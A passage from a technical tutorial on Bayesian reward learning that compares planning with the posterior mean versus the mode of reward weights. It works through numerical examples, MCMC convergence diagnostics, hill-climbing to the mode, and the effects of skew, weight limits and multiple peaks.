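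In the example, E[V(w)] = 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.98 = 0.995. Under the mean weights, x and y earn 0.55 each and z earns 0.77. A planner that uses the mode takes x, with an expected policy loss of 0.995 − 0.55 = 0.445. One that uses the mean takes z, with an expected loss of 0.995 − 0.77 = 0.225, about half as much. Option z is the best of the three under only one candidate, and the least probable one, but it is never worse than the best by more than 0.30, whereas x can lose a full 1. (Choi and Kim, as *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) recounts, object that the mean can yield a policy inconsistent with the demonstrated behaviour.)

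The proof needs the value of a fixed policy to be linear in the reward, and this doesn't require a reward that is linear in features. Ramachandran and Amir work with a separate reward for each state, collected in a vector R, and a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The values of a policy π from each starting state are

V^π(R) = (I − γT^π)⁻¹R,

where T^π holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another under π. The matrix in front of R depends on where the policy goes, not on the rewards, so averaging over R gives the value under the average reward. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, extend the result to continuous state spaces. They need rewards to be bounded and episodes to be either discounted or finite, which lets them swap the average over rewards with the average over trajectories.

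Ramachandran and Amir state their theorem more broadly than the proof allows. They compute the shortfall d from each starting state and combine the shortfalls into a p-norm, (d₁ᵖ + d₂ᵖ + …)^(1/p). At p = 1 this is the plain sum, which Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis also use to compare methods, and the theorem holds. It holds for any weighted sum as well, because the policy optimal for the mean reward has the highest expected value from every state at once. They claim it for every p, however, and a small case shows that this fails. Take two starting states and two equally probable reward functions, R₁ and R₂:

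| Start | Option | Loss under R₁ | Loss under R₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | b | 0 | 1.1 |
| 2 | c | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | d | 1.1 | 0 |

Maximising the mean reward selects a and c, which each have an average loss of 0.50, compared with 0.55 for b and d. With a and c, exactly one start has a loss of 1 under each reward function, so the 2-norm is 1 under both. With b and c, there is no loss under R₁ and the 2-norm is 1.49 under R₂, which averages 0.74. Minimising the average 2-norm therefore selects b and c, because two losses under the same reward function add less to it than the same losses under different reward functions. The difference rarely matters, since most planners maximise an average over starting states.

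The theorem also gives a reason to hand over a reward function and not just a policy. The posterior over w doesn't change when the robot moves to a new environment, so planning with the same mean reward gives the lowest expected loss there too. Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) base their main measure in *Active Inverse Reward Design* on this. A simulated designer chooses between reward functions in one training environment, and the researchers then plan with the posterior mean in many unseen ones and record the reward lost. In one task, shopping for flights, each test presents 100 new flights with 20 features. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the theorem to tell when learning is finished. If the lowest expected loss is zero in every environment under consideration, planning with the mean reward is optimal under every reward function that still has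 posterior probability. In the three-vector example the lowest expected loss is 0.225, so learning isn't finished.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a person who gives a robot one order at each step and sometimes gives the wrong one. The robot infers w from the orders so far and may then do something else. If each step is independent of the next, the best such robot acts on the posterior mean, and its expected reward is at least that of a robot that always obeys. A designer who cares more about obedience than reward, at least early on, has a reason to use the maximum-likelihood estimate instead. Milli and colleagues prove that, given a loose enough bound on the estimate's length, a robot using it follows the first order if any estimate of w would lead it to do so. A robot using the posterior mean may refuse that order because its prior outweighs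 the evidence from the order.

### What the theorem assumes

The posterior has to be correct, including the noise level β. Suppose the learner sets β too high, which gives the answers too much weight, and computes probabilities of 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10 instead of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The mean becomes (0.81, 0.23), so the robot takes x, and the expected loss under the correct posterior is 0.445, the same as with the mode.

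Milli and colleagues prove that a wrong β doesn't affect how a robot acts if it uses the maximum-likelihood estimate, because the error changes the estimate's length but not its direction. They see this as a reason to prefer that estimate to the theoretically optimal mean. But the result requires the length of w to be free. Suppose a person favours the first feature in three comparisons and the second in one, on pairs that differ by one unit of a single feature. Among weight vectors of length one, the most likely one lies 25 degrees from the first axis if β = 1 and 41 degrees if β = 10. A learner that fixes the length of w, as it should before averaging, therefore needs a decent estimate of β whether it uses the most likely sample or the mean.

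A posterior can also be wrong because the model lacks a feature that the user cares about. Milli and colleagues simulated this for the maximum-likelihood robot and found that it could earn less reward than a robot that simply obeys. When the model instead had extra, irrelevant features, the robot still outperformed the obedient one. Averaging the samples can't fix a missing feature, because no sample gives it any weight.

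The theorem adds up losses measured under different weight vectors, which makes sense only if one unit of reward means the same under each. Scaling the vectors to length one is a reasonable default, but a designer might prefer to measure loss as a fraction of the best achievable reward, V(w), if this is positive for every candidate. Then L = 1 − w·Φ(π)/V(w), which is still linear in Φ(π), so the theorem applies to the average of w/V(w). In the example, V(w) is 1, 1 and 0.98, so the average barely changes.

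Minimising the average loss ignores how the loss is spread. It treats a certain loss of 0.2 and a one-in-ten chance of losing 2 as equal, though a risk-averse designer would prefer the first. Whether this matters depends partly on what the reward measures. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis start from the expected utility hypothesis, which holds that people choose among gambles as if maximising the average of some numerical utility. In their example, an agent collects gold coins in a maze with traps, and its utility is the logarithm of the number of coins if it gets out. The agent prefers a certain 10 coins (utility 2.30) to an even chance of 1 or 30 (average utility 1.70), although the gamble yields more coins on average. If w already describes such a utility, averaging takes the user's caution into account. Comparisons between two recorded trajectories don't establish that it does, because the user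 never chooses between gambles.

The robot must also have no chance to learn more after the choice. Suppose it could ask the user for the exact weights, at a loss of 0.1, and then pick the best option. Its total loss would be 0.1, less than half the average loss from z. No fixed reward for x, y and z would make the robot ask, because asking helps only if the robot can change its choice afterwards. Milli and colleagues avoid this issue by having the person give orders whatever the robot does, so the robot has no reason to act just to gain information.

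Finally, the planner has to find the optimal policy. If its policy earns 0.05 less than the best possible under the mean reward, the expected policy loss rises by exactly 0.05. This shortfall can be large. Schwarzer and colleagues trained simulated robot arms to pick up an object and place it at a goal, and even with the true reward function the arms covered only about 90% of the distance on average. If the mean reward is harder to optimise than the mode, planning with the mean can give a higher expected policy loss than planning with the mode, despite the theorem.

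Small errors in the mean are tolerable. Schwarzer and colleagues show that if an estimated reward is within δ of the mean reward in every state, following its optimal policy loses at most 2Cδ in expected value, where C is 1/(1 − γ) with discounting and the number of steps without it. The example has a single step, so C = 1. Option z has the highest mean reward by 0.22, so it remains the best choice under any estimate that is within 0.11 of the mean for all three rewards. With γ = 0.99, C is 100, and an error of 0.001 per step can reduce expected value by up to 0.2. This is the worst case, in which every error pushes the planner in the wrong direction.

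### Staying close to a reference policy

Developers who train a language model with a learned reward usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, normally the model as it was before this training. The objective is

w·Φ(π) − λ KL(π, π_ref),

where KL(π, π_ref) is the divergence of the new policy from the reference and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty doesn't depend on w, so the posterior average of the objective is m·Φ(π) − λ KL(π, π_ref). The best policy is again the one that is optimal for the mean reward, now with the penalty included. The entropy bonus of many reinforcement learning algorithms works the same way.

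For a single choice among options, the optimal policy multiplies each option's reference probability by exp(reward/λ) and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the reference policy picks x, y and z equally often and λ = 0.1. The optimal policy for the mean weights picks z 82% of the time and x and y 9% each, and its expected objective is 0.68. The optimal policy for the mode picks x 95% of the time, and its expected objective is 0.47.

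The length of the mean, 0.78 here, now affects the policy. The samples disagree about direction, which shortens the mean and shrinks the differences in reward. The policy therefore stays closer to the reference, as it should given the disagreement. Rescaling the mean to length one removes this effect unless λ grows by the same factor, from 0.1 to about 0.13.

### Predicting the next answer

A learner may also want to predict how the person will answer the next comparison, either to choose a useful question or to check the model against held-out answers. Suppose β = 1 and, under the posterior, B's reward minus A's is equally likely to be 0 or 6. The probability that the person picks B is 0.50 if the difference is 0 and 0.998 if it is 6, which averages to 0.75. The mean difference is 3, which gives a probability of σ(3) = 0.95.

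The averaged probability is the better prediction. A standard way to score predictions is log loss: if the learner predicts B with probability p, it pays −ln p if the person picks B and −ln(1 − p) otherwise. If the person picks B with probability q, the expected loss is

−q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

This loss is linear in q, so only the posterior average of q matters, and the loss is lowest when p equals that average. Here the averaged prediction has an expected log loss of 0.56. The prediction from the mean reward has an expected log loss of 0.80, which is worse than the 0.69 from always predicting 50%. The mean reward is still right for choosing between A and B, because that choice depends only on which is better on average.

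No single reward gives the right prediction for every pair, although a reward difference of 1.09 would give the right probability, 0.75, for this one. Suppose the two values come from one weight that is either 0 or 6, and that the pair above differs by one unit of the feature. For a pair that differs by half a unit, the averaged probability is 0.73, which a weight of 1.95 would match. For a pair that differs by two units, the averaged probability is again 0.75, but the matching weight is 0.55. With any fixed positive weight, the predicted probability approaches 1 as the difference in the feature grows, but the averaged probability never exceeds 0.75 because there is an even chance that the person doesn't care about the feature.

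*A taxonomy of estimator consistency on discrete estimation problems* uses the name minimum expected KL estimator for the parameter value whose predictions are closest on average, in KL divergence, to those of the true value. This is the best choice for prediction if the learner can keep only one weight vector. The posterior mean and the mode generally differ from it, though one of them may match it by chance. For example, on the one-weight curve, the averaged probability for a pair that differs by one unit is exactly 5/7, which happens to equal the mode's prediction. A learner that has stored its samples doesn't need to choose one weight vector, because it can compute the probability of the answer under each sample and average the results.

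## Compute both estimates from the samples

A planner needs a single weight vector. Averaging the samples takes one line of code, and so does picking the one with the highest density. The average is a good estimate of the posterior mean if the chain has run long enough, and there are standard ways to check that. The highest-density sample is close to the mode only when there are very few weights. With dozens of weights, it is so far from the mode that you have to run an optimizer from that sample to find it.

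### From chain to average

A chain often starts at a random point with very low posterior density and takes a while to reach the region that holds most of the probability. The samples from this stretch, called the burn-in or warm-up, distort the average, so one discards them before averaging. Suppose a chain on the one-weight curve starts at w = −10, its first 50 samples average −5, and the next 950 average 1.08, the true posterior mean. The average of all 1,000 is then 0.78. These early samples don't affect the search for the most likely sample, because later samples have higher densities. That search should include the warm-up, because if the chain started at the result of an optimiser, the first sample may have the highest density of the run.

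Many samplers also adjust their settings during the warm-up, such as the size of their proposals. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) explains that they then hold these settings fixed, because a chain that keeps adapting may no longer converge to the posterior.

Theory is little help in deciding how long the warm-up should be. Ramachandran and Amir prove that their sampler, PolicyWalk, gets close to the posterior in a number of steps that grows only with the square of the number of states, N. The proof needs a uniform prior and rewards no larger than about 1/N. They argue that the limit on rewards is no real restriction because the rewards can be rescaled afterwards, but with the noise level held fixed, smaller rewards imply more random behaviour, so the result covers a flatter posterior than the learner may want. The constant in the bound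 also includes a factor of e⁴⁰, or about 10¹⁷, when the discount factor is 0.9, rewards are at most 1/N and the confidence parameter (their counterpart of β) is 1.

In practice, researchers run several chains from scattered starting points and compare them. For one weight, let W be the average variance within a chain, V the variance of the chains' averages, and n the number of samples per chain. The usual statistic is

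R̂ = √((n − 1)/n + V/W).

Once the chains no longer depend on their starting points, V is much smaller than W and R̂ is close to 1. For example, two chains of 1,000 samples, each with variance 1, whose averages are 0.2 and 1.0 give V = 0.32 and R̂ = 1.15, so they need to run longer.

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) reports an R̂ of at most 1.01 for every reward in a small grid world. Two chains can meet that threshold while their averages differ by a fifth of a posterior standard deviation, so R̂ alone doesn't show that the mean is accurate. It also can't reveal a region of the posterior that every chain has missed.

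For the accuracy of the mean one needs the effective sample size,

n_eff = n / (1 + 2ρ₁ + 2ρ₂ + …),

where ρₖ is the correlation between samples k steps apart. The standard error of the average is the posterior standard deviation divided by √n_eff. If the correlation shrinks by a constant factor ρ at each step, the formula simplifies to n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). A chain of 10,000 samples with ρ = 0.99 is then worth only 50 independent ones, and its average has a standard error of 0.14 posterior standard deviations.

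Samplers differ a great deal in this respect. Metropolis–Hastings proposes random jumps, and it either rejects most of them or moves in small steps. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo uses the gradient of the log posterior to propose points that are far away but still probable. The No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS) is a version of it that extends each path until the path starts to turn back. *A comparison of Markov Chain Monte Carlo algorithms for Bayesian inference* (2026) tested samplers on models of material behaviour and found effective sample sizes of 45–55% of the draws for NUTS and 1.5–3% for Metropolis–Hastings. However, each NUTS draw needs many evaluations of the model, so its effective sample size per evaluation was only 0.25–0.4%, lower than for Metropolis–Hastings.

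Recent papers use widely different numbers of samples. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), which fits a model of people's puzzle-solving ability, runs four NUTS chains with 1,000 warm-up steps and 2,000 kept steps each, then averages all 8,000 draws. Studies of inverse reinforcement learning often use far fewer because they sample again after every new demonstration. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 warm-up steps and then 200, 500 or 1,000 samples, depending on the environment, and keeps every other one. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws 200 samples and generally thins them to 50.

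Thinning saves memory and later computation, but it usually makes the average slightly worse. With ρ = 0.5, 200 samples have an effective size of 67. Keeping every fourth one leaves 50 samples with an effective size of 44. Averaging every sample after the warm-up is therefore the better choice when only the mean is needed.

The required n_eff depends on the decision. If policy P beats policy Q by 0.05 on average over the posterior, and the gap has a posterior standard deviation of 0.5, then n_eff must be (2 × 0.5/0.05)² = 400 for the average gap to be two standard errors from zero. It therefore makes sense to compute R̂ and n_eff for the reward gap between the leading policies as well as for each weight. If the gap is too small for 400 samples to show which policy is better, choosing the wrong one loses little reward on average.

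If the program drew the samples from a distribution q other than the posterior, as happens with the approximate likelihood that Bıyık and Sadigh use for speed, each sample needs a weight ω = s(w)/q(w), where s(w) is again the posterior density without its constant. The estimate of the mean is then Σωw/Σω. If a few weights are much larger than the rest, the estimate depends mostly on those samples. The quantity (Σω)²/Σω² gives the equivalent number of equally weighted samples. For four samples with weights 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is about 1.9.

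Samples from an ordinary chain need no weights, because the chain already visits each region in proportion to its probability. Weighting them by their stored densities in effect squares the density. On the one-weight curve, this mistake would move the mean from 1.08 to 1.00, towards the mode.

### From the best sample to the mode

To find the mode, a program starts at the most likely sample and climbs. Write dᵢ for the features of the trajectory that the person picked in comparison i minus those of the other one. The log posterior and its gradient are

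g(w) = Σ ln σ(β w·dᵢ) + ln p(w) + constant,

∇g(w) = β Σ (1 − σ(β w·dᵢ)) dᵢ + ∇ ln p(w).

Each comparison pulls w in the direction dᵢ, most strongly when the current w gives its answer a low probability. The climb goes as follows.

1. Compute g for every sample and start from the highest.
2. Compute the gradient there.
3. Take a step along the gradient. If g falls, halve the step and try again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the gradient is close to zero.

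The slope of the log posterior on the one-weight curve is 5 − 7σ(w). The most likely of the five draws was 1.2, where the slope is −0.38. Starting there and repeatedly adding half the slope to w gives 1.01, 0.94 and 0.92, close to the mode at 0.916. Newton's method, which divides the slope by the curvature, reaches 0.916 in two steps.

For linear rewards this climb can't get stuck on a lower peak. The second derivative of ln σ(z) is −σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is always negative. Along any direction v, the curvature of the log likelihood is therefore

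−β² Σ σᵢ(1 − σᵢ)(v·dᵢ)², with σᵢ = σ(β w·dᵢ),

and no term in this sum can be negative, so the curvature is never positive. A function with this property is concave. A log-concave prior, such as a Gaussian or a uniform prior over the unit ball, adds another concave term, so the whole log posterior is concave and any local maximum is also the global one. With a Gaussian prior the curvature is strictly negative in every direction, and there is exactly one maximum. With a uniform prior a whole set of vectors can tie for the maximum if the comparisons contain no information about some direction.

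The same methods apply outside robotics. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, describe the model as a form of logistic regression, for which fast and reliable optimisers have long existed. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) ranks research proposals by maximum likelihood, using a simple update rule that converges to the global optimum. The updates stop when no score changes by more than one part in 10⁸, or after 10,000 rounds. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) combines the Bradley–Terry likelihood with a Gaussian prior, which gives a concave log posterior, but runs Metropolis–Hastings and ranks by the posterior mean.

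A Gaussian prior also gives a better stopping rule than stopping when the changes become small. If the prior's variance is s² in every direction, the distance from w to the mode is at most s²‖∇g(w)‖. With a standard normal prior, a gradient of length 0.001 means the mode is within 0.001 of w.

The likelihood isn't concave in w and β together, so if β is unknown, one can climb in the product βw or repeat the climb for several fixed values of β. The likelihood also generally isn't concave when the reward is nonlinear in its parameters or when the data come from a mixture of users with different weights. In those cases the posterior can have several peaks, and the starting point determines which one the climb reaches.

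The argument also fails if w must have length exactly one, because the set of unit vectors is curved. Suppose β = 1, one comparison favours a trajectory with one more unit of the first feature, and four comparisons about one unit of the second feature split two against two. The best unit vector is (1, 0), but hill climbing around the circle can get stuck at the opposite point, (−1, 0). Any small move away from that point increases the size of the second weight, which lowers the log-likelihood of the four split answers by more than the move raises the log-likelihood of the first comparison.

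Gradient ascent restricted to vectors of length one can get stuck at a local maximum that is not the best one. To avoid this, run the ascent over the whole unit ball, dividing w by its length whenever a step takes it outside. If the ascent ends on the surface, its result is also the best vector of length one. If it ends inside, a shorter βw fits the data better, which suggests that β is too high.

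### If nobody stored the densities

Some programs save only the weight vectors, but one can recompute every density if the comparisons, β and the prior are still available. For linear rewards, this takes one matrix multiplication to get all the margins β w·dᵢ, plus a logistic function and a sum.

If only the vectors remain, one would have to estimate the density from how closely they cluster. This works for one or two weights but fails for many. With 65 weights, a histogram with just two bins per weight needs 2⁶⁵ cells, about 4 × 10¹⁹. Methods based on the distance to the nearest samples also have too little data in many dimensions. In 2025, Bajgar and colleagues used one with the five nearest neighbours to measure the spread of their posterior. It worked poorly on a grid world with 100 separate rewards, and they replaced it with a normal distribution that had the mean and covariance of the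 samples.

A fitted normal distribution peaks at the sample mean, so fitting one can't distinguish the mode from the mean. Kernel density estimation, which places a bump on each sample and adds up the bumps, has a similar defect. In many dimensions, narrow bumps barely overlap, so nearly every sample becomes its own peak. Very wide Gaussian bumps merge into a single peak at the sample mean. Without the data or the densities, it is more honest to report the mean and label it as the mean.

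### How far the best sample is from the mode

If the d weights have independent standard normal posteriors, the posterior mode and mean are both zero. The log density of a sample w is −‖w‖²/2 plus a constant, so the most likely sample is the one closest to zero.

The squared distance ‖w‖² is a sum of d squared standard normals, so it follows the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, which has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). Brown and Niekum's Atari work uses d = 65 features, which gives a mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 11.4. Most samples therefore lie between 6.5 and 9.4 standard deviations from the mode. Few samples fall near the mode, even though the density is highest there, because the region around it has so little volume. Halving the radius of a 65-dimensional ball divides its volume by 2⁶⁵.

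Among N independent samples, the closest one lies near the distance r at which

P(χ²_d < r²) = 1/N,

since one expects a single sample within that distance. For d = 65 and N = 100,000 the solution is r² = 27.3, so r = 5.2. For d = 4 the probability has a simple form, 1 − e^(−r²/2)(1 + r²/2). It equals 1/1,000 at r² = 0.091, which gives r = 0.30.

The sample mean is much closer to zero. Each of its d components has variance 1/N, so its expected squared distance is d/N. The square root, √(d/N), is 0.03 for 65 weights and 100,000 samples, and 0.06 for 4 weights and 1,000 samples. The table includes 29 weights because that is the largest number in *The Missing Coefficients*.

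| Weights | Typical sample | Best of 1,000 | Mean of 1,000 | Best of 100,000 | Mean of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.006 |
| 29 | 5.4 | 3.3 | 0.17 | 2.7 | 0.02 |
| 65 | 8.1 | 5.9 | 0.25 | 5.2 | 0.03 |

With four weights, the most likely sample approximates the mode tolerably well. With 65, its density is about a millionth of the density at the mode, and drawing more samples barely helps. The best of ten billion independent samples would still be about 4.0 standard deviations from the mode, and getting one within one standard deviation would take about 10⁴⁶ samples.

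Both estimates are less accurate when the samples are correlated. If a chain of 100,000 samples has an effective size of 1,000, the distance of its mean from the peak grows from 0.03 to 0.25, and its best sample is probably between 5.2 and 5.9 from the peak. Stretching the Gaussian so that some weights are more uncertain than others doesn't change these distances if we measure them in posterior standard deviations along each direction. In a skewed posterior, the mean and the mode differ, so the sample average no longer estimates the mode. The best sample still misses the mode because there is so little volume near the peak.

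### What the distance costs

The expected squared error of an estimate a is the total posterior variance plus ‖a − m‖², where m is the posterior mean. In the 65-dimensional Gaussian, the total variance is 65. The sample mean adds almost nothing to this, so its expected squared error is about 65. The most likely of 100,000 samples adds 27, for a total of 92, and a sample picked at random adds 65, for a total of 130. The mean of three independent samples adds 65/3, for a total of about 87, which is lower than the error of the most likely of 100,000 samples.

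The error in direction is just as large. When the Gaussian's mean is 10 standard deviations from zero, the best sample typically points about 28 degrees away from the mean, and a random one about 39 degrees. The average of all the samples is off by about 0.1 degrees.

For a robot the relevant cost is policy loss. Let π_m be the optimal policy for the posterior mean m and π_a the optimal policy for the estimate a. The expected policy loss of any policy π is a constant minus m·Φ(π), so using a instead of m adds

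m·Φ(π_m) − m·Φ(π_a) = (m − a)·(Φ(π_m) − Φ(π_a)) + a·(Φ(π_m) − Φ(π_a)).

The last term is at most zero, because π_a has the highest reward under a. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the other term on the right is at most the product of two lengths. The extra expected policy loss is therefore at most

‖m − a‖ × D,

where D is the largest distance between the feature counts of any two policies.

In the earlier example with options x, y and z, the mean is (0.55, 0.55) and the mode is (1, 0), a distance of 0.71. The options furthest apart are x and y, at 1.41, so the bound on the extra loss is 0.71 × 1.41 = 1.00, while the actual extra loss is 0.22. Rescaling a to the positive length that brings it closest to m can tighten the bound without changing the policy. Here (1, 0) becomes (0.55, 0), and the bound drops to 0.78.

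In the 65-dimensional Gaussian, the bound is 5.2D for the best sample and 0.03D for the sample mean. These are worst cases, because the error usually doesn't point exactly along the difference between two policies. Suppose there are only two policies, their feature counts are one unit apart, and the better one scores 0.5 higher under the mean weights. The best sample's error along that direction is typically 5.2/√65 = 0.65. A planner that uses the best sample picks the worse policy about 22% of the time, compared with 31% for a random sample and practically never for the sample mean. The extra expected loss is 0.11 for the best sample and 0.15 for the random one. A planner that searches thousands of policies is at more risk, because it is more likely to find one whose features line up with the error.

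### Computing time

Both estimates take little computation when rewards are linear and the features are stored. For 66 comparisons and 65 features, one evaluation of the log likelihood takes about 4,300 multiplications, so a Metropolis–Hastings chain of 100,000 steps takes about 430 million. Each step of Newton's method builds and solves a 65-by-65 system, which takes roughly 370,000 multiplications. Twenty steps take 7.4 million, less than 2% of the chain's total. Finding the mode with Newton's method therefore adds little computation for a learner that already has the samples, and a learner that wants only the mode doesn't need to run the chain.

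Learning from demonstrations costs far more because of the planning problem at every step. The sampler in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* saves some time by starting each one from the previous solution. In 2024 Bajgar and colleagues avoided the problem by sampling the long-run values of actions and computing the rewards from them, which is much easier than the reverse. They call the method ValueWalk and compare it with PolicyWalk, both in its original form and with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. These are the seconds per effective sample in grid worlds of three sizes:

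| Method | 9 states | 36 states | 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18.4 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

In the largest grid, PolicyWalk would take about 27 hours to reach an effective sample size of 400, while ValueWalk would take about 5 minutes. The advantage from the gradient alone grows from almost nothing with 9 rewards to thirteenfold with 144. So a poor result per evaluation for NUTS on one set of models is a weak reason to avoid it when there are many weights.

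Even ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours on simulated control tasks such as balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. AVRIL, an approximate method that fits a normal distribution to each reward, took 1 to 5 minutes. In the smallest grid world, however, AVRIL's distributions for some states were much too narrow, and the true rewards of the goal and the obstacle were extremely improbable under them. Averaging samples from such a distribution estimates the mean of the wrong posterior, and neither R̂ nor the effective sample size can detect this error.

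## Find out why the two estimates disagree

Running an optimizer from the most likely sample to the mode removes any disagreement caused by the chain missing the peak. Any remaining gap comes from the shape of the posterior: skew, a hard limit on the weights, several peaks, or a mixture whose components swap labels. Some of these gaps are harmless, but others mean that one of the estimates is unusable.

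### Skew from few comparisons

Skew separates the mean from the mode on the one-weight curve. In a list of samples, it shows up as a lopsided histogram and as a difference between a weight's mean and its median. Keeping the share of answers at four in five and adding comparisons gives:

| Comparisons | Mode | Mean | Gap | Standard deviation | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
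| 5 | 0.916 | 1.083 | 0.167 | 0.93 | 0.18 |
| 50 | 1.316 | 1.350 | 0.034 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 1.379 | 1.383 | 0.004 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

Going from 50 to 500 comparisons shrinks the posterior's standard deviation about threefold and the gap between its mean and mode about ninefold. The log posterior g is a sum with one term per comparison, so its second and third derivatives at the mode both grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons, n. The standard deviation is about 1/√(−g″), which shrinks like 1/√n. The gap is about g‴/(2(g″)²), which shrinks like n/n² = 1/n. As n grows, the posterior approaches a normal distribution, whose mean and mode are equal (the Bernstein–von Mises theorem).

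The same thing happens in other coordinates. *Laplace's Method Approximations for Probabilistic Inference in Belief Networks with Continuous Variables* (2013) uses the example of a coin that lands heads on two of every ten flips, with a uniform prior. By its formulas, the probability of heads has a posterior mean of 0.25 and a mode of 0.20 after 10 flips, and a mean of 0.206 and a mode of 0.200 after 100.

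For several weights, Katsevich (2023), in *The Laplace approximation accuracy in high dimensions*, derives a correction that moves the mode towards the mean. With a Bradley–Terry likelihood and a Gaussian prior it becomes

mean ≈ mode + ½ β³ H⁻¹ Σ σᵢ(1 − σᵢ)(2σᵢ − 1)(dᵢ·H⁻¹dᵢ) dᵢ,

where H is minus the matrix of second derivatives of g at the mode, and dᵢ and σᵢ are the feature difference and the predicted probability of answer i, as before. The factor 2σᵢ − 1 is positive for answers that the mode predicts correctly and negative for the others, so the correction tends to make w longer. Scaling both estimates to length one therefore removes part of this gap.

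The correction also helps identify the cause of a gap. On the one-weight curve it predicts a gap of 0.15, and the actual gap is 0.167, so skew explains nearly all of it. If the actual gap is several times the prediction, it probably has another cause besides skew.

The number of comparisons needed depends on the number of weights. With d weights and n comparisons, the gap is at most of order d/√n posterior widths, times a factor that depends on the model. Katsevich shows that the correction reduces the error to order (d/√n)³. With 4 weights, d/√n falls to 0.1 at 1,600 comparisons. With 65 weights, this takes 422,500 comparisons. The Atari work used 66, which makes d/√n about 8, so the bound gives no useful guarantee there.

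Durante, Pozza and Szabo (2023), in *Skewed Bernstein-von Mises theorem and skew-modal approximations*, found the effect in real clinical data. A normal distribution centred at the mode gave a noticeably wrong posterior mean in a study with 27 observations and 3 parameters, and again with 333 observations and about 130 parameters. They attribute the errors mainly to skew. For a particular posterior, Kasprzak, Giordano and Broderick (2022), in *How good is your Laplace approximation of the Bayesian posterior?*, give bounds on the error in the mean that can be computed without knowing the true parameters, and work out the constants for logistic regression. The mean of the Laplace approximation is the mode, so these bounds also apply to the gap between the mode and the posterior mean.

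Skew is not a fault in the posterior and needs no repair, so the loss still decides which estimate to use.

### Limits on the weights

These results assume that the true weights lie inside the region the prior allows. Suppose the prior is uniform and limits one weight to between −1 and 1, β = 1, and a person picks the trajectory with one more unit of that feature 90% of the time. The model can't give that choice a probability above 73%, so the likelihood keeps rising up to the limit and the mode is exactly 1. The posterior mean is 0.95 after 100 answers, with a standard deviation of 0.05. After 1,000 answers, the mean is 0.994 and the standard deviation is 0.006.

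Both the gap and the width now shrink like 1/n, so the gap stays at about one standard deviation however much data arrives. *The Bernstein-von Mises theorem and nonregular models* (2012) proves in general that if the true value is on the boundary, the posterior can converge at this faster rate, and its limiting distribution has gamma-shaped components instead of normal ones. A histogram of the samples rises up to the boundary and stops there.

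With a single limit on the length of w, the two estimates differ mostly in length, and rescaling removes that difference. With separate limits on each weight, they can also differ in direction. For example, suppose no weight may be negative, and the density of the collision weight c is proportional to e^(−10c). The mode is 0 and the mean is 0.1. A planner that uses the mode ignores collisions, while one that uses the mean still avoids them when doing so sacrifices little other reward.

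The limit belongs in the prior if it reflects something the designer knows, such as that more collisions are never better. If it is only a convenience, as with a unit ball and β fixed at 1, it is worth relaxing the limit or raising β and rerunning the chain.

### Several peaks

The posterior has a single peak when the data come from one user, the reward is linear, the likelihood is Bradley–Terry and the prior is log-concave. A single peak isn't guaranteed when the reward is learned from demonstrations, because the likelihood then depends on Q*(s, a), the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. Choi and Kim (2011) prove in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that Q* is a convex function of the rewards. The log-likelihood is one convex function minus another, so it can have several peaks.

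Ramachandran and Amir consider such posteriors typical of inverse reinforcement learning, and argue that the mean represents them better than a MAP estimate does. A higher peak can contain less probability than a lower, wider one. For example, if 30% of the probability forms a normal peak at w = 0 with standard deviation 0.1, and 70% forms another at w = 3 with standard deviation 0.3, the narrow peak is higher, 1.20 against 0.93, so the mode is 0. The mismatch between height and probability can be much larger with many weights. If two normal peaks in 65 dimensions have equal probability and one is half as wide in every direction, the narrower peak is 2⁶⁵ times as high.

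With one of the priors that Ramachandran and Amir propose, the posterior has a mean but no mode. For planning tasks, where a few states are goals and most have little reward, they suggest a beta distribution that peaks at both the lowest and the highest allowed reward. Its density is infinite at both limits, so the posterior density has no maximum.

The mean isn't representative in the two-peak example either. It is 2.1, where the density is about 1% of either peak's height. But the average of two very different explanations of the same behaviour can still be plausible. In a small grid world, Bajgar and colleagues found two explanations for an expert's walk to the goal. Either the goal has a positive reward, or the other states have negative rewards and the goal ends the episode. A reward function halfway between the two also explains the walk. *Defining Admissible Rewards for High Confidence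 Policy Evaluation* (2019) shows why this holds for linear rewards. The weights under which the demonstrations are within ε of optimal form a convex set, so an average of weights from that set is also in it.

When the posterior has separate peaks, chains often settle in different places, or hill-climbing runs started from different samples end at different modes. The next step is to count the samples around each peak and ask the user a question whose expected answer differs between the peaks. If the user can't be asked, the mean still gives the lowest average policy loss for a single user, provided that the chains visited each peak in proportion to its posterior probability.

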